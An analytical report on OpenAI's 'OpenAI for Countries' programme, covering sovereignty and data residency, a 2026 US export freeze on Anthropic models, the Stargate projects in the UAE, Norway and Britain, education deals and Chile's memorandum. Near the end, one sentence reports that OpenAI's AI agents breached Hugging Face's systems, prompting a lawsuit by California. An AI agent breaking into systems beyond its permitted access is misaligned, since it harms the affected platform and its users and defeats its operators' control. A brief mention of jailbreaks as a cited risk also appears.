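OpenAI has answered concerns about sovereignty with data residency, which lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally. This can satisfy a domestic law requiring data to stay in the country, a real benefit for a hospital or a tax office, but it does not settle who has control. The security paper of May 2025 makes this harder for partners because it bars anyone from entering OpenAI's information systems without the company's approval. The more firmly OpenAI controls those systems, the harder it would be for the company to tell an American judge that it cannot reach the data on them.

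A government can settle most of this before it signs by establishing who operates the data center, who holds the encryption keys and how long OpenAI keeps conversations. Afterwards, published counts of the US orders OpenAI receives for data in partner countries would show whether such orders are common or the risk is mostly theoretical.

### Dependence and the alternatives

Schaake's warning about a switch-off seemed speculative in 2025, but a year later the US government imposed something very like one on a competitor of OpenAI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). DW reported that the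 government cited the risk of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and that Anthropic considered the problem minor. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

OpenAI has come under similar pressure. In July 2026, a CNBC report carried in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and was starting to determine which companies and organisations could use the latest models. The US has also asked laboratories to hold back new models from the AI Security Institute of the UK, a close ally, according to *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR. IPPR considers it "a realistic possibility" that Britain could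 lose critical systems. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued that the country needed its own AI for the same reason.

The episode offers some reassurance to defenders of American suppliers. The freeze lasted less than three weeks, and Cody argues that it was difficult to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. It also threatened to hurt the US industry. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. If a government wants American AI to be used everywhere, it has good reason to avoid frightening customers.

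This reassurance may not apply to a single country in a dispute with Washington. The order against Anthropic was disruptive partly because the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. A national ChatGPT running in a national data center is already separate, so OpenAI could suspend it without affecting anyone else. However, a country that owns the chips and the building could then load another model, perhaps with worse results, while one that only rented the capacity may lose the use of the chips as well and keep only the power connection.

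The other model would probably be an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. This complicates the choice between America and China that Lehane described. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and once a ministry has a copy, neither Beijing nor Washington can withdraw it. But the model would keep any slant from its training. The ministry would also need chips, most likely American ones, and would have no guarantee of a newer model.

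Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), published five days after the launch, questioned whether countries had to choose between the US and China. Many states have hedged between great powers for decades, and Chatham House saw no obvious reason for them to pick a side yet. It accepted that Europe would stay dependent on foreign semiconductors and probably on American cloud services, but noted that India and Brazil had built their own digital identity and payment systems at a fraction of what richer countries had spent. It suggested that middle powers pool their efforts in public AI models and shared infrastructure, while conceding that this "may be a moonshot".

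Brookings, an American think tank, cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the figure reported for China. It advises middle powers to give up on self-sufficiency but keep enough capacity and bargaining power "to avoid dependence becoming subordination". Meinhardt and colleagues similarly recommend arrangements that give a country more choices while preserving its access to the best models, and favour open-source AI as one way to do so. Altman has moved some way towards the critics on ownership. In November 2025 he wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025).

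On present evidence, buying from OpenAI is reasonable for a country that could later stop using it, but dangerous for one that couldn't. Officials could test this by running a ministry's everyday work on an open-weight model for a month and recording how much worse the results were and how long the change took. They could then write that time into the contract as a notice period. A tax office that can switch in a week has little to fear from Washington, but a hospital system that would need two years should insist on owning its chips and keeping a second model ready.

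## What partner countries have received so far

Within five months of the launch, OpenAI had announced data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Emirati project had its first two buildings by December 2026. In April 2026, Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that OpenAI had never contracted for, and OpenAI paused its British plans. Most other partners signed up for something cheaper, usually ChatGPT for schools, training for teachers and officials, or help for start-ups.

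| Offered in May 2025 | Closest deals | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in the country | UAE, 1 gigawatt | Buildings for the first 200 MW complete, December 2026 |
| | Norway, 230 MW | Microsoft rents capacity meant for OpenAI, April 2026 |
| | UK, up to 8,000 chips at first | Paused, April 2026 |
| Customized ChatGPT for citizens | Estonia, localized version for schools | More than 20,000 students, May 2026 |
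| | Malta, free ChatGPT Plus | Agreed, May 2026 |
| Security controls | UAE, restricted access to computing | Announced by the two governments, May 2025 |
| Joint start-up fund | Greece and Ireland, start-up support | Accelerator and training, not a fund |
| Partner's investment in Stargate | UAE | Pledged, no sum given |

### Data centers

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE about two weeks after the launch. It planned a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. The site is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that Trump and the Emirati president had unveiled the week before. This "in-country" capacity could also serve other countries. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, which could serve nearly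 half the world's population from there.

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, drew on six people familiar with the project. Some of them said the Emirates would probably spread the later phases across the country instead of building a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The $30 billion first phase would stay where it was, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI spoke of "good progress".

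*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. That is within the year OpenAI had named, and an achievement in a country under missile attack. But a data center goes live when its chips are installed and running, and finished buildings don't establish that this has happened or that OpenAI has begun to use the site.

OpenAI's commitment in Norway was weaker from the start. *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI's announcement, described a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, with cheap hydropower and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British data center company, would build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI said only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or committed customer. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft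 Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale without reaching an agreement. Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the campus, agreed to rent another 30,000 chips there.

Norway kept its data center but lost OpenAI as a tenant, and with it the site's link to OpenAI for Countries. Nscale and Aker had promised to work on priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and they could still provide that access with Microsoft as the main customer.

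The British plan was smaller. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. At the Norwegian ratio of 2.3 kilowatts a chip, they would draw about 18 megawatts at first and 71 later. The chips were meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain for public services, finance, research and national security, where it matters most which country's law applies to the data.

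On 9 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Stargate UK. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would move forward when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no planning applications and no construction under way for data center capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named.

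The regulation in question was mainly copyright. The British government had planned to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, but retreated after protests from musicians and other artists. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called this reason for the pause "laughable", since companies face similar copyright problems elsewhere in Europe. It also fits this project poorly, because OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run finished models, and rules on training data barely affect that. Energy is a more convincing explanation. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, accepted that both concerns were real but told Computer Weekly that they were "unlikely to be the whole story". He pointed to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and suspected that the company also wanted to press ministers for clearer support. Bloomberg Law also linked the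 pause to an effort to control spending before the listing.

### ChatGPT for citizens

Estonia has received the closest match to the customized ChatGPT described in the launch text, but it is for pupils and teachers rather than every citizen. Its education ministry is introducing ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, through a foundation called AI Leap. OpenAI (2026) said in a progress report of 20 May 2026 that the program had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, under 2 percent of Estonia's population of about 1.4 million. ChatGPT Edu was still being adapted to Estonian schools, and the company described localizing the tools as part of the next phase.

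Estonia is also trying to find out whether the tool helps. AI Leap, the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying its effect on how the students learn, and OpenAI has committed itself to publishing the findings. Until they appear, the evidence from partner countries consists mostly of counts and surveys that OpenAI has chosen to release:

- In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 each, or roughly one a day, which suggests that many were trying the tool out.
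- In Slovakia, more than nine in ten of the university educators surveyed reported higher productivity, and put the saving at around five hours a week. They were judging their own work, and the survey did not measure what their students learned.
- In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" a state assistant called Siraj, a word that could cover a single question.

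Siraj is part of a national programme led by a Jordanian government council. That makes it similar to an assistant built by a ministry, and OpenAI's extra commitments for its consumer products need not apply to such assistants.

Malta went furthest in providing ChatGPT to citizens. In May 2026 it agreed to give them free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). A free subscription widens access but does not adapt the model to Maltese language and law.

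The Emirates were to be "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI explained this as giving people across the country "the ability to access" its technology, which does not commit it to providing free or upgraded accounts. The more tangible use came later, inside the government. At the start of November 2026, Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, signed four agreements with OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists them as covering government services, energy, investment and education. The emirate also began a project to make its rules machine-readable, with food imports as the first trial. AI will help check applications against the regulations, and officials will keep the final decision.

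### Security

The Emirati deal shows most clearly what security meant in practice, and Washington set many of the terms. The May 2025 framework reserves the campus's computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). An Emirati ministry may well use the site, but as a customer of an approved provider. The two governments agreed to tighten checks on who uses the computing, and the Emirates promised measures to stop the technology from being diverted. The Straits Times reports that the country also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

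OpenAI's own security paper covered theft and tampering, but it was the threat of a missile that changed the project. Reuters could not establish how much changes such as blast-resistant concrete and drone interceptors would affect the budget or schedule.

### Start-ups

Greece and Ireland received advice for start-ups instead of the joint fund. In Greece, OpenAI set up an accelerator, a program that gives selected young companies guidance and contacts for a limited time. It did so with Endeavor Greece, an organization that supports entrepreneurs, under a memorandum that the development minister also signed. The accelerator chose 21 start-ups from 240 applications. In Ireland, OpenAI works with Dogpatch Labs, a start-up hub in Dublin, to help founders build AI into their products.

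These programmes may be useful, and they spare taxpayers the risk of a fund, but mentoring does not cover a start-up's salaries for two years. They also benefit OpenAI, since founders who learn on its models are likely to keep buying them. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* mentions a larger sum, $235 million, for an OpenAI applied AI lab in Singapore, but a company lab is not a fund for local founders. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an investment agreement under which AI will assist with the investing.

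### Money for Stargate

The United Arab Emirates accepted the stricter form of the return obligation. It had to invest in Stargate's infrastructure in the United States as well as in the Abu Dhabi cluster, an arrangement OpenAI called "dual investments".

OpenAI gave no figure for the American half. It mentioned an Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that was an earlier promise covering the whole economy. Even a published sum would be hard to interpret, because the Emirati fund MGX was already backing Stargate and some of the pledged money might have gone there anyway. The Emirates also had another reason to invest. According to The Straits Times, they made the investment and broke with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, which the US government controls, not OpenAI.

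In November 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds in the region were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. This financing is separate from the pledge. The money would go to the company as a whole, with no obligation to spend it on Stargate.

In OpenAI's announcements, neither Norway nor Britain promises to invest in Stargate, and the Chilean agreement rules out any investment commitment. Altman had presented such investment to the Senate as the partner countries' side of the deal, but only one country is known to have agreed to it, a state with large sovereign funds that was already an investor.

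### Counting to ten

OpenAI's initial goal was ten "projects". Two weeks later, when it announced Stargate UAE, it restated the goal as "10 partnerships across key countries and regions". A partnership is much easier to complete than a project because it requires only a signed agreement.

By that measure, OpenAI reached its goal in about eight months. RTÉ's January 2026 report *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* counted eleven countries and noted that each deal was structured differently. It gave Norway as an example, three months before Microsoft stepped in. OpenAI's partners in Norway were two companies, though OpenAI had said it would talk to government officials while in the country.

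Later counts are no more reliable. In November 2026 El Mercurio, a Chilean newspaper, reported that ten countries had signed before Chile, including South Korea, Britain, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. That is one fewer than in January, although Malta and Singapore had made agreements in between. These reports and OpenAI's education programme name seventeen countries in total. Only one country has an OpenAI data center built or under construction at any of the three Stargate sites described here.

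### Osborne and the turn to public services

In December 2025 OpenAI put George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in charge of OpenAI for Countries. A month later in Davos, where the World Economic Forum meets, he and Chris Lehane presented governments with a broader programme covering education, health, training and certificates in AI skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-up accelerators. South Korea's water authority, for instance, was discussing a real-time warning system for floods and other water disasters.

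In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) gave the programme a new rationale, writing that OpenAI had launched it because of a "capability overhang", the gap between people who exploit what AI can already do and everyone else. The heaviest users rely on its advanced reasoning about seven times as much as typical users, and some countries use it three times as much per person as others. Income doesn't fully explain the difference, since Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the leading users of tools that carry out tasks.

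In May 2025, OpenAI had given a different reason, that countries wanted their own Stargates. Osborne's post does not mention Stargate, though it includes "AI-ready infrastructure" among the things countries can improve. The new rationale also changes what a partner needs. A country short of computing capacity needs power, land and billions of dollars, while one with an overhang needs training and subscriptions, which OpenAI can supply in months.

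The first education partners were Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Conference of Italian University Rectors. Singapore joined in May 2026.

### The Chilean memorandum

Chile's agreement shows that a partnership can involve few commitments. On 17 November 2026, science minister Ximena Lincolao and Altman signed a three-page memorandum. El Mercurio obtained the text and described it in an article republished by the Latin American newspaper group GDA, *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The two sides will explore using ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and products for health and cybersecurity in the public sector. They will also consider training for civil servants and support for start-ups, and OpenAI representatives will join monthly working meetings at the ministry.

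The memorandum does not commit anyone to investments, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile, and any services will need separate contracts. Unlike the May 2025 offer, it does not include a data center or require Chile to invest in Stargate. It also serves civil servants before citizens and provides mentoring instead of a fund.

This has an obvious advantage for Chile, which can withdraw. The dispute in Chile was about what might follow the memorandum. Gael Yeomans, a left-wing deputy, asked whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data, and for what purpose. The memorandum does not authorize access to state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), but it leaves the conditions for handling data to future contracts. Claudia López, a researcher, warned on Cooperativa radio that those contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. Ricardo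 Baeza-Yates, a prominent Chilean computer scientist, asked whether the country wanted to depend on a company with "so little ethics". California had sued OpenAI that week over alleged safety failures, after the company's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Among the supporters, Eduardo Cretton, a right-wing deputy, said some critics seemed to want the state to remain a pedal-powered tank that sends people from one office to the next. Patricio Cofré of the consultancy EY expected simpler procedures and better service, provided that Chile set clear rules on data and measured the results. The contracts both sides were debating did not yet exist, and Yeomans should get her answer before the ministry signs the first one.

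The US government backs the memorandum more visibly than it backed the original offer. OpenAI wrote that the US Commerce Department's "American SI Exports Program" supports the partnership and that OpenAI is an anchor partner in the program. This is probably a newer name for the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Steptoe explains that the program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, models, security, data systems and cloud services. *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited groups of American companies to apply between April and June 2026. The department calls the standing groups a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers, and gives the groups it designates priority access to federal financing.

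The export programme is the kind of "commercial diplomacy" Altman asked for in 2024. The May 2025 offer called for partner countries to help pay for data centers in America. Under the export programme, the US government may instead help finance what American companies sell to those countries. Finance ministers will find this far easier to accept, though buyers normally have to repay export credit.

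### Local needs or a smaller offer

OpenAI says its partnerships vary because they "reflect local needs, priorities, and capacity", in Osborne's words. Lehane had already said on the day of the launch that there would be no standard deal, so this explanation was not made up afterwards. It also fits many of the cases. Estonia already had good digital services and wanted AI in its classrooms, and Trinidad and Tobago would have little use for a one-gigawatt data centre.

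This explanation does not fit Norway or Britain. Both had a site, a builder and an announcement from OpenAI, and neither had decided that it would prefer teacher training. In Norway, Microsoft's contract is good evidence that the power, the building and the demand for chips were adequate. The project lacked OpenAI's commitment to rent the capacity. In Britain, OpenAI cited local conditions, but electricity prices were already known to be high when it announced the project seven months earlier. It is more likely that OpenAI became more careful with long leases as its stock market listing approached, and that it shifted its offer towards software and training, which cost it little.

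However, OpenAI has not given up on foreign data centers. Constantin reports that Osborne has courted Canada as a site for them. Canada has a large supply of hydropower and is a close enough ally that access to chips should not be a problem, so a deal there would depend mainly on whether OpenAI is willing to sign a lease.
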